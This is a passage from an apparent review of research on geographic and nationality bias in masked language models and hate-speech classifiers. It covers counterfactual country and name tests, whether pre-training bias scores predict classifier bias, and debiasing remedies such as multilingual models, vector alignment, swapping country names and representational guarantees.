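The results for cities are less consistent. "I am from Irapuato" raised the probability of hate for 80 posts, while "I am from Irapuato, Mexico" raised it for 247, which suggests that the word "Mexico" matters more than anything the classifier has learned about where Irapuato is. But adding "Mexico" to "Puebla" only increased the number from 93 to 117.

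### What the averages conceal

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the four models that they had scored with HERB on hatespeech18 and counted the labels that changed when they added a country. These are the averages over all countries:

| Model | Changed from harmless to hate | Changed from hate to harmless |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.07% | 1.36% |
| ALBERT | 1.79% | 4.73% |
| RoBERTa | 0.33% | 4.94% |
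| BART | 1.01% | 1.30% |

Every model changed more labels from hate to harmless than from harmless to hate, as would happen if the introduction made posts look milder regardless of the country it named. These percentages are therefore a poor measure of regional bias. A classifier that relabelled the same 20 posts for every country would have a high percentage even though it treated every country the same.

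Li and colleagues also report the averages without Ireland or Mexico, and these are almost the same. For ALBERT, leaving out Ireland changes the first figure from 1.7914% to 1.7944%. A single country can hardly move an average over about 250, so this small change doesn't mean that Ireland has little effect.

The tiny differences do make it possible to work out each country's own result, although Li and colleagues do not do this. If A is the average over N countries and A′ is the average without Ireland, then Ireland's own rate is

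A′ + N(A − A′)

With 250 countries, ALBERT's rate for Ireland is 1.7944 − 250 × 0.0030, or 1.04%, which is five posts out of 478. The other rates also correspond to very close to whole numbers of posts, which suggests the calculation is right.

| Model | Ireland: to hate | Ireland: to harmless | Mexico: to hate | Mexico: to harmless | Extra hate verdicts for Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
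| ALBERT | 5 | 22 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| RoBERTa | 0 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 12 |
| BART | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

All four classifiers labeled more posts as hate when the writer was from Mexico than from Ireland. The difference was between 1% and 2.5% of the posts. This is small for any one post, but it could affect many people on a large website.

### Harmless comments that mention Afghanistan

Ahn and Oh looked at real comments that already named a country. They ran a BERT classifier on a public dataset of comments labelled as toxic or harmless, and computed its false positive rate, the share of harmless comments it classified as toxic.

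| Country named | Toxic share of training comments | False positive rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 6.5% | 12.9% |
| Iraq | 4.2% | 10.3% |
| Iran | 8.1% | 8.4% |
| France | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Ireland | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Italy | 2.0% | 1.7% |

A harmless comment was more than seven times as likely to be flagged if it mentioned Afghanistan as if it mentioned Italy. However, the comments also differ in other ways. Those about Afghanistan are more likely to discuss war and terrorism, and words such as "bomb" may cause some of the errors. A counterfactual test that replaced "Afghanistan" with "Italy" in the same comments would show how much the name itself contributes. The samples may also be small. Ahn and Oh's table has no counts, and four errors in 31 comments would produce a rate of 12.9%.

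One simple explanation for the pattern is the training data. Comments naming Afghanistan, Iraq or Iran were labelled toxic more often than those naming the three European countries, so a classifier could learn to treat these names as signs of toxicity even if it had learned no such association in pre-training. The match isn't exact, since Iran has the highest share of toxic training comments but only the third-highest false positive rate.

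### Swapping people's names

Barriere and Cifuentes ran their name-swapped tweets through four ready-made classifiers widely used on Twitter data. They swapped the names of people, although their abstract refers to "country names". For each country, they made 50 versions of every usable tweet in their set of 8,891. The table shows how the number of tweets in each class changed compared with the original tweets.

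| Names from | Hate | Offensive | Anger | Optimism | Negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +23.5% | +4.8% | +2.7% | +0.6% | +5.4% |
| United States | +22.0% | +6.1% | +4.0% | −0.5% | +5.0% |
| Germany | +19.0% | +3.3% | −0.2% | −4.8% | +6.4% |
| India | +10.0% | −1.6% | +8.7% | −6.1% | +7.9% |
| Turkey | +7.5% | −0.3% | +4.8% | −11.9% | +6.8% |
| Morocco | +2.0% | −4.9% | +60.3% | −33.2% | +4.2% |

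The 23.5% and the 60.3% represent very different numbers of tweets, because each is a percentage of the tweets already in its class, and hateful tweets were rare. British names reduced the number of non-hateful tweets by only 0.2%, so about two in a thousand changed to hateful.

The hate speech results may rest on only a few tweets. The increase is a multiple of 0.5% for all 15 countries in the full table, which strongly suggests that the starting number of hate predictions was 200. With 50 versions per tweet, 200 predictions correspond to four original tweets. The 23.5% increase would then be 47 more hate predictions among roughly 26,000. If this inference from the published percentages is right, the ranking of countries for hate speech is not very reliable.

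The result for anger is much more substantial. Each tweet gets one of four emotions, so the changes in the four classes must cancel out. This implies that anger made up about 18% of the original predictions. Moroccan names therefore moved about 11 in every 100 tweets into the anger class.

As with Li and colleagues' prefix, comparisons between countries are more informative than comparisons with the original text. Names from every country, including the United Kingdom, made the tweets' predicted sentiment more negative. Barriere and Cifuentes suspect this is because a random name often fits a tweet less naturally than the original.

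### Why country names and personal names can have opposite effects

In Li and colleagues' test, naming an African country as the writer's origin made a text more likely to be labeled hateful than naming a European one did. In the name-swapping test, British names increased that likelihood the most and Moroccan names the least. Both results could be correct, since a country and a personal name usually play different roles in a text.

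"I am from Uganda" describes the writer, but a name in an abusive tweet often belongs to the target. Barriere and Cifuentes give an example that begins "I do not like you", followed by a name and an insult. If a classifier learned mostly from abuse aimed at people with English names, it may detect the same abuse less reliably when the target has a Moroccan name. The low figure for Morocco would then put Moroccans at a disadvantage, because more abuse against them would stay online. But Barriere and Cifuentes did not check the classifications against correct labels, so their results do not show whether the extra hate classifications for British names were correct.

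Familiarity may also matter, since the sentiment classifier tended to be more positive about versions of a tweet that the pre-trained model rated as more likely, although the correlation was only 0.14. In an earlier study, *Are Text Classifiers Xenophobic?* (2024), Barriere and Cifuentes swapped names in tweets in ten languages and found that a multilingual sentiment classifier gave more positive predictions when the names came from the language of the tweet. This looks more like a bias toward names that fit the text than a fixed ranking of countries. Familiarity doesn't explain the result for anger, though, because among versions with Moroccan names, the correlation between how unlikely the text was and the probability of anger was only 0.02.

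A personal name is also an imperfect sign of nationality. Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured but Not Erased*, point out that Mohammed is now one of the most registered names in the United Kingdom. They took questions about nationality that the text didn't answer, so the correct response was always "unknown", and replaced nationalities with names while keeping each person's role the same. For example, "Indian family" became "Santhosh's family". GPT-4o's error rate with names was 68% of its rate with nationalities, and GPT-4o-mini's was 76%. However, these figures include every wrong answer, whether or not it matched a stereotype.

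### Whether bias before fine-tuning predicts bias afterwards

Li and colleagues argue that HERB scores can indicate how biased a fine-tuned classifier might be, because the models ranked similarly in both tests. HERB ranks ALBERT highest, followed by RoBERTa, BERT and BART. Ranking the models by the total share of changed labels gives the same order, except that BART comes before BERT. The difference between Mexico and Ireland in the recovered figures is a better measure of bias and fits HERB more closely, with 12 posts each for ALBERT and RoBERTa, 7 for BERT and 5 for BART.

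This is encouraging but weak evidence. With only four models, a random order has a one-in-six chance of matching HERB's ranking at least as well as the changed labels do. BERT and BART differ by only two posts in the recovered figures.

Larger studies have mostly found little connection between bias in word representations and bias in the systems built on them. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained hundreds of systems on word embeddings whose bias they had deliberately raised or lowered. They measured the embeddings' bias by how close words for different groups were to words such as "career" or to pleasant and unpleasant words, and checked whether the systems made more errors for one group than for another. The test closest to regional bias, on Spanish hate speech against migrants, showed no overall correlation.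 The researchers attribute the few correlations in narrower conditions mainly to noise.

These were fixed word vectors, so the result does not apply directly to BERT. The two measurements also used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with matching word lists and found moderate to high correlations for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but still little or none for hate speech detection.

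Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tested 28 masked language models. These were seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, plus three altered versions of each of the seven that were meant to be less biased. One of their three pre-training scores is the attention-weighted form of the unmasked likelihood that HERB uses. The table shows how well this score agreed with gender bias in three tasks, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposite.

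| Task | Score taken before fine-tuning | Score taken after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting an occupation from a biography | −0.20 | 0.11 |
| Judging how similar two sentences are | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Even the highest value, 0.30, means the two rankings agreed on only about 65% of the pairs of models, when chance would give 50%. Part of the mismatch may come from the data, since the sentences behind the pre-training score cover many kinds of bias and the tasks concern only gender. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a pre-training score correlated strongly with bias in a task when computed on the task's own dataset, but had no correlation with it (r² = 0.025) when computed on another dataset.

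Kaneko and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which both the texts and the labels can be biased. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on RoBERTa with about 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For each of 50 terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", they measured how negative RoBERTa's predictions were in sentences about people described by that term. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic comments and computed the false positive rate for comments containing each term.

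The two measures had a correlation of 0.59, so terms with worse associations before fine-tuning tended to get more false positives afterwards. But most of this correlation disappeared once Steed and colleagues accounted for how often each term appeared in toxic training comments. A 10% increase in toxic mentions went with a 6.3% rise in the false positive rate, while a large increase in negative associations went with a rise of only 3.7%. The researchers suggest that the same cultural prejudices appear in both the pre-training text and the fine-tuning data. This fits Ahn and Oh's table, where the countries with more toxic training comments also had more false positives.

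Steed and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa that had never been pre-trained. In the occupation task, its differences between men and women were almost the same as the pre-trained model's, with a correlation of 0.93. This is strong evidence that biased fine-tuning data can produce a biased classifier without pre-training. The evidence from the toxicity task is weaker because accuracy fell from 94% to 67%, and it is hard to infer how a working classifier behaves from the errors of such a poor one.

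Li and colleagues and Kaneko and colleagues test whether models with higher bias scores produce more biased classifiers, while Steed and colleagues compare groups within one model. A bias score that can't predict which model will produce the more biased classifier could still be useful for comparing groups, for example as a warning that a classifier should be tested on comments about Iraq. HERB can't provide such a warning because it ignores the direction of associations.

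### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

The link appears stronger in generative models adapted by prompting, which leaves their parameters unchanged. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes earlier research as mixed, with weak correlations under fine-tuning and stronger ones under prompting. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) used the same measure of bias before and after prompting in four models. The correlation was at least 0.94 for gender and occupation. For nationality it was at least 0.42, the lowest minimum among the characteristics they tested.

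High correlations are less surprising here, since the parameters stay the same and the two tests measure almost the same thing. The link between associations and decisions can disappear when the decision is less similar to the association test. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight recent models to guess the social status of people with various Chilean surnames. Seven of them clearly associated elite surnames with higher status than common ones. The models then scored applicants for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid who had identical evidence but different surnames. For five models, the effect of an elite surname was less than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction, and no model clearly favoured elite surnames by more than that.

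Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20. Eight models are too few to rule out a stronger link, and surnames that suggest social class may work differently from places. The applications also contained plenty of relevant evidence, which reduces the influence a stereotype can have. Sivakumar and colleagues' results support this explanation. When it was unclear which of two workers a pronoun referred to, Llama 3 8B's rate of choosing an occupation differed by an average of 49 percentage points between male and female pronouns. When the grammar made the referent clear, the difference was 7 points. If place names work the same way, they will mostly affect borderline posts, and a test set full of obvious hate speech would underestimate the bias.

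## Attempts to reduce the bias

Researchers have tried to reduce geographic bias in masked language models by replacing the model, transforming its vectors, editing its training text and training it further on neglected countries. Most of these methods lower at least some of the bias scores they target. Fewer studies check whether classifiers become fairer, and their results are less encouraging.

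Ahn and Oh compared three remedies using their Categorical Bias score, which measures how unevenly an attribute such as "enemy" changes the probabilities of country names. "Extra training" in the table means more masked-word training on text in the same language.

| Language | Original BERT | Extra training only | Extra training, country names swapped | Extra training, aligned with English | Multilingual BERT | Multilingual BERT, extra training |
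|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.62 | – | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| German | 5.84 | 5.60 | 4.83 | 3.99 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Turkish | 8.36 | 3.74 | 3.85 | 2.98 | 10.63 | 3.05 |
| Spanish | 12.37 | 10.60 | 2.27 | 9.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Korean | 15.29 | 7.00 | 7.46 | 5.62 | 392.89 | 261.24 |
| Chinese | 65.41 | 44.42 | 40.96 | 43.69 | 208.28 | 21.72 |

### Replacing the model with a multilingual one

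The simplest remedy is to use multilingual BERT instead of a BERT trained on one language. Ahn and Oh reasoned that each language has its own disfavoured countries, so the biases might offset each other in a model trained on many languages. The bias score fell from 12.37 to 0.98 in Spanish but rose from 15.29 to 392.89 in Korean.

They attribute the difference to the amount of training text. The Korean and Turkish Wikipedias are about a tenth the size of the German one, and multilingual BERT performs poorly in languages with little text. Chinese doesn't fit this explanation, since it has plenty of text and its score still tripled.

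The Korean score is far too high to reflect prejudice alone. At that level, an attribute typically shifts a country's probability by a factor of about 400 million, so the model probably can't predict Korean country names reliably. Multilingual BERT shares one vocabulary among about a hundred languages and probably splits many of these names into pieces. The score multiplies the probabilities of the pieces, which compounds the errors. Extra training on Chinese text reduced the multilingual model's score from 208.28 to 21.72, which suggests that much of the original Chinese score came from too little training in the language. Some of the improvement in Spanish may likewise come from better handling of names.

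Classifiers built on multilingual BERT do not show the same improvement. In *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) fine-tuned models to rate reviews from 1 to 5 and compared their ratings of sentences that differed only in the group mentioned. The German test used terms for immigrant groups, and the Spanish test used immigrants' first names. Classifiers that combined multilingual BERT with English reviews were at least as biased as single-language classifiers. Multilingual pre-training caused a large increase in bias in German, and the English reviews caused one in Spanish. Yet multilingual BERT had lowered the Categorical Bias score the most in these two languages.

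Levy and colleagues pre-trained their own models on equal numbers of Wikipedia articles in each language, so that differences in quantity would not distort the comparison. Multilingual pre-training had no consistent effect on the bias of the resulting sentiment classifiers, but fine-tuning on several languages at once tended to increase it.

### Aligning one language with another

Ahn and Oh designed their second remedy for languages with less text. They take pairs of translated sentences, match the corresponding words, and collect the words' vectors from the Korean BERT (X), for example, and from the English BERT (Y). They then find the orthogonal matrix that brings the first set closest to the second:

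W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖²

Ahn and Oh multiply the Korean model's vectors by an orthogonal matrix W, which rotates or reflects them without changing their lengths or the angles between them. They retrain the output layer that predicts masked words, while keeping BERT and W fixed. They chose English as the target because it had the lowest bias score.

The Korean score fell from 15.29 to 5.62 with alignment, but extra training without alignment lowered it to 7.00. Extra training alone accounts for about 86% of the fall in Korean and a similar share in Turkish. German is the only language in which most of the improvement depends on alignment. Replacing W with a random matrix gave a score of 6.09 in Korean and a slightly better result than the real alignment in Chinese.

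This is unsurprising, because a rotation keeps all the information in the vectors and the retrained output layer can learn to undo it. For the same reason, alignment probably wouldn't make a classifier fairer, though Ahn and Oh did not test this. Fine-tuning a classifier discards the masked-word output layer, which leaves the original BERT followed by a rotation.

Aligned models found names in text about as well as unaligned ones when BERT's parameters were kept fixed, scoring 71.4 and 72.1 out of 100 in German. But an ordinary BERT with all its parameters retrained scored 86.6, and in Chinese it beat the aligned model by 28 points. Anyone who needs that accuracy would have to retrain the whole model, which might undo the alignment.

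### Swapping country names in the training text

The third remedy replaces "Mexico" in some sentences with "China", "France" or "Egypt", so that the training text mentions each country about equally often. This should also weaken associations. If words about war appear near every country's name, the model should be less likely to link them with Iraq in particular.

Compared with extra training on unedited text, the fairest baseline, swapping lowered the Spanish score from 10.60 to 2.27 and helped a little in German and Chinese, but slightly worsened the Korean and Turkish scores. It also adds false statements to the training text, since "Mexico City is the capital of Mexico" can become "Mexico City is the capital of Egypt". Ahn and Oh's only downstream task, finding names in text, would not detect any resulting loss of geographical knowledge.

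Swapping can also produce bad grammar. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, Galea and Borg (2025) swapped gendered words in Maltese and found errors in 25.5% of a sample of 200 edited sentences, because other words have to agree with the ones replaced. Country names cause similar problems in French, where "in Mexico" is "au Mexique" but "in France" is "en France". *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a method in which a language model picks the replacement that best fits the sentence. That should help with grammar, but the sentence about Mexico City would still be false with any other country.

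The results can also vary greatly between models. In *Multiple-Debias*, Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) swapped words for gender, race and religion and measured how far each model's share of stereotypical choices was from 50%. For gender in Spanish, swapping words in a single language increased this distance from 4.3 to 22.8 points in multilingual BERT but reduced it from 8.6 to 0.3 in XLM-R, which is also multilingual. Swapping in five languages at once reduced it to 3.8 in multilingual BERT and 3.3 in XLM-R. The study used only one random seed, so chance may explain part of the difference between models.

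### Training for equal predictions

Most newer remedies for encoders target gender, race or religion. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), for example, compares four methods on BERT and RoBERTa, all for gender. One of the few with results for nationality comes from Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (a different Lan from the one who introduced ALBERT). They first use prompts to find which groups a model associates with a situation, and then write sets of sentences that differ only in the group. Further training minimises

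L = (1/n) Σ D(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here pᵢ is the model's prediction for the blank in sentence i, p̄ is the average prediction over the n sentences, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The loss is zero when the predictions are the same for every group.

They trained the models only on gender and race, but also tested them on other kinds of stereotype. The table shows how often each model preferred the stereotypical sentence in pairs about nationality, where 50% means no overall preference.

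| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62.9% | 64.2% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 47.2% |
| TinyBERT | 54.7% | 46.5% |
| CamemBERT (French) | 62.5% | 37.9% |
| FrALBERT (French) | 60.5% | 60.9% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that reducing one kind of bias partly reduces others, but the nationality results hardly support this. Only TinyBERT ended noticeably closer to 50%. CamemBERT had preferred the stereotype and afterwards preferred its opposite about as often. The method reduced general ability only slightly, with BERT's average score on a standard set of language tasks falling from 79.24 to 79.09. Training on nationality directly might work better, but they did not report such a test.

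Zhou and Lu (2025) tested a method in *Bias Beyond English* that finds the main direction in which a model's vectors change when words for social groups are swapped, then removes that direction from the model's final vectors. With only English data, the method reduced XLM-R's bias by 22% in English and 38% in Chinese. Zhou and Lu don't break these figures down by type of bias, and the swapped words they describe concern gender, race and religion, so the effect on nationality bias is unknown.

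### Training further on neglected countries

Zhou and colleagues addressed poor representation rather than stereotypes. Training on more text did not solve the problem on its own. Multilingual BERT still recovered the names of the countries with the largest economies about twice as often as the names of those with the smallest. The researchers think the additional text, much of it in German, French and Polish, repeats the existing imbalances.

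The researchers then chose 20 countries at random, including India, Iceland, Uganda and Chad, and trained BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences about each. After four passes through the text, BERT recovered these countries' names 44.6% of the time, up from 31.8%. For the other 114 countries, the rate fell from 31.6% to 28.9%.

Because the second group has so many more countries, the average over all 134 fell slightly, from 31.6% to 31.2%. BERT had mostly learned to guess the 20 countries more often. They made up 18% of its answers before the training and 44% afterwards, although one of them was the right answer only 15% of the time. Training on every country in equal amounts might avoid this, but it requires enough text about each one. The experiment didn't test whether the new sentences taught BERT any stereotypes about the 20 countries.

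### Representational guarantees

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers give important names a minimum quality of representation, which they call a "representational guarantee". It would cover the three properties they measured: each country's name would have its own token, its vector would be distinct enough from those of other countries, and the model would be able to produce the name when it is the right answer. They also want developers to publish how often words occur in the training text, so that users can see which places are likely to be poorly represented.

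A guarantee sets only a minimum, so BERT could still hold more information about France than about Haiti. The first part of the guarantee would require little change for countries. BERT's vocabulary lacks single tokens for 59 of the 193 United Nations members, and adding them would enlarge it by about 0.2%. The new tokens would still need training, since a token the model has never seen carries no information. Cities would be harder to add because Zhou and colleagues' list has about 2,900 with one-word names and more than 100,000 people, which is nearly a tenth of the number of entries in the whole vocabulary.

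The other two parts are less developed. Zhou and colleagues don't specify how distinct a vector should be or how to ensure that a model recognises a name. Somebody would also have to decide which places are important. A guarantee wouldn't prevent stereotypes either, since English BERT already has a token for Somalia and readily predicts it in sentences about pirates.

### What a remedy should aim at

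A score of zero on Ahn and Oh's measure is a sensible goal for honesty, but for sailors it would require a model to associate them equally with Malta, an island, and Chad, which has no coast. Lan and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their method, since Christians really are more likely than followers of other religions to be in churches.

Treating all groups the same can also be wrong in a classifier. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that it makes no sense to require hate-speech detectors to ignore which group a text is about. For example, "Go back to where you came from" is usually more hostile when the target is an immigrant. A better aim is for the detector to make as few mistakes on posts about Ugandans as on posts about the Irish.

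A lower bias score is weak evidence that a remedy has achieved any of this, because different measures can disagree. When Galea and Borg trained English BERT on text with swapped gender words, its preference for stereotypical sentences fell from 60.5% to 55.6%. But its score on SEAT, which compares the similarity of sentence vectors, rose from 0.62 to 0.75. (Their text says that both scores fell, but their table shows the increase.)

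A lower bias score can also result from poorer comprehension. Zhou and Lu measured about half as much bias in Thai as in Chinese in Qwen 2.5, a text-generating model without proper support for Thai, and they attribute the difference to its poor comprehension of the language. A debiasing method that made a model less accurate about countries could appear to work for the same reason.

Even a real reduction in bias may only shift the prejudice from one country to another. Ahn and Oh warn that after alignment, the country most strongly linked with "enemy" in Korean may change from Japan to another country. Their score would still improve if the overall differences shrank.

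The most direct way to check a remedy in a classifier is to run a counterfactual test before and after applying it, and to compare the accuracy for each place. Changing the fine-tuning data may also work better than changing the pre-trained model, since Steed and colleagues found that the fine-tuning data explained most of the link between the pre-trained model's associations and the fine-tuned classifier's false positives.

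### Why one word list does not suit every culture

Researchers also have to decide which associations to reduce, and these differ between cultures. In *Towards Region-aware Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Borah, Garimella and Mihalcea (2025) studied this for gender by training separate word embeddings on English web pages from six continents and running the same standard tests on each. A positive score means that men are linked more with the first topic in a test and women more with the second.

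| Test | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America | South America | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.80 | 1.51 | 1.61 | 1.89 | −0.57 | 1.73 |
| Science and arts | 1.25 | 0.33 | −0.66 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The North American text shows almost no gender bias for science and arts, but it has the highest score for career and family.

Borah and colleagues then looked for topics that each continent's web pages link with women or men, and paired them up. They tested the pairs by timing volunteers who sorted faces and topics, once in the predicted combination and once in the reverse, in varying order. African volunteers took 0.72 seconds longer with the reverse combination for a pair linking women with dating advice and men with religion, compared with 0.27 seconds longer for the standard pair, which links women with family and men with career. However, there were only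 six volunteers per continent, and some pairs seem to reflect chance patterns in the web pages, such as one from Oceania that links women with weight loss and men with building boats.

The traits used in tests of places also need adapting to the language and culture being tested. HERB's word list comes largely from English-language research on gender, Ahn and Oh translated one list of attributes into each language they tested, and Zhou and Lu translated sentences written about American stereotypes. The groups need adapting too. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a new list of social groups, made for the Netherlands because some groups on existing lists, such as Sikhs, were irrelevant to hate speech there.

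Local trait lists make comparison harder, because a difference between Korean and German scores could come from the words rather than the models. One solution would be to use a shared list to compare languages and a local list to choose and test a remedy. The Korean list would include traits that Korean writers attribute to Japanese people, even if nobody describes Japanese people that way in German.
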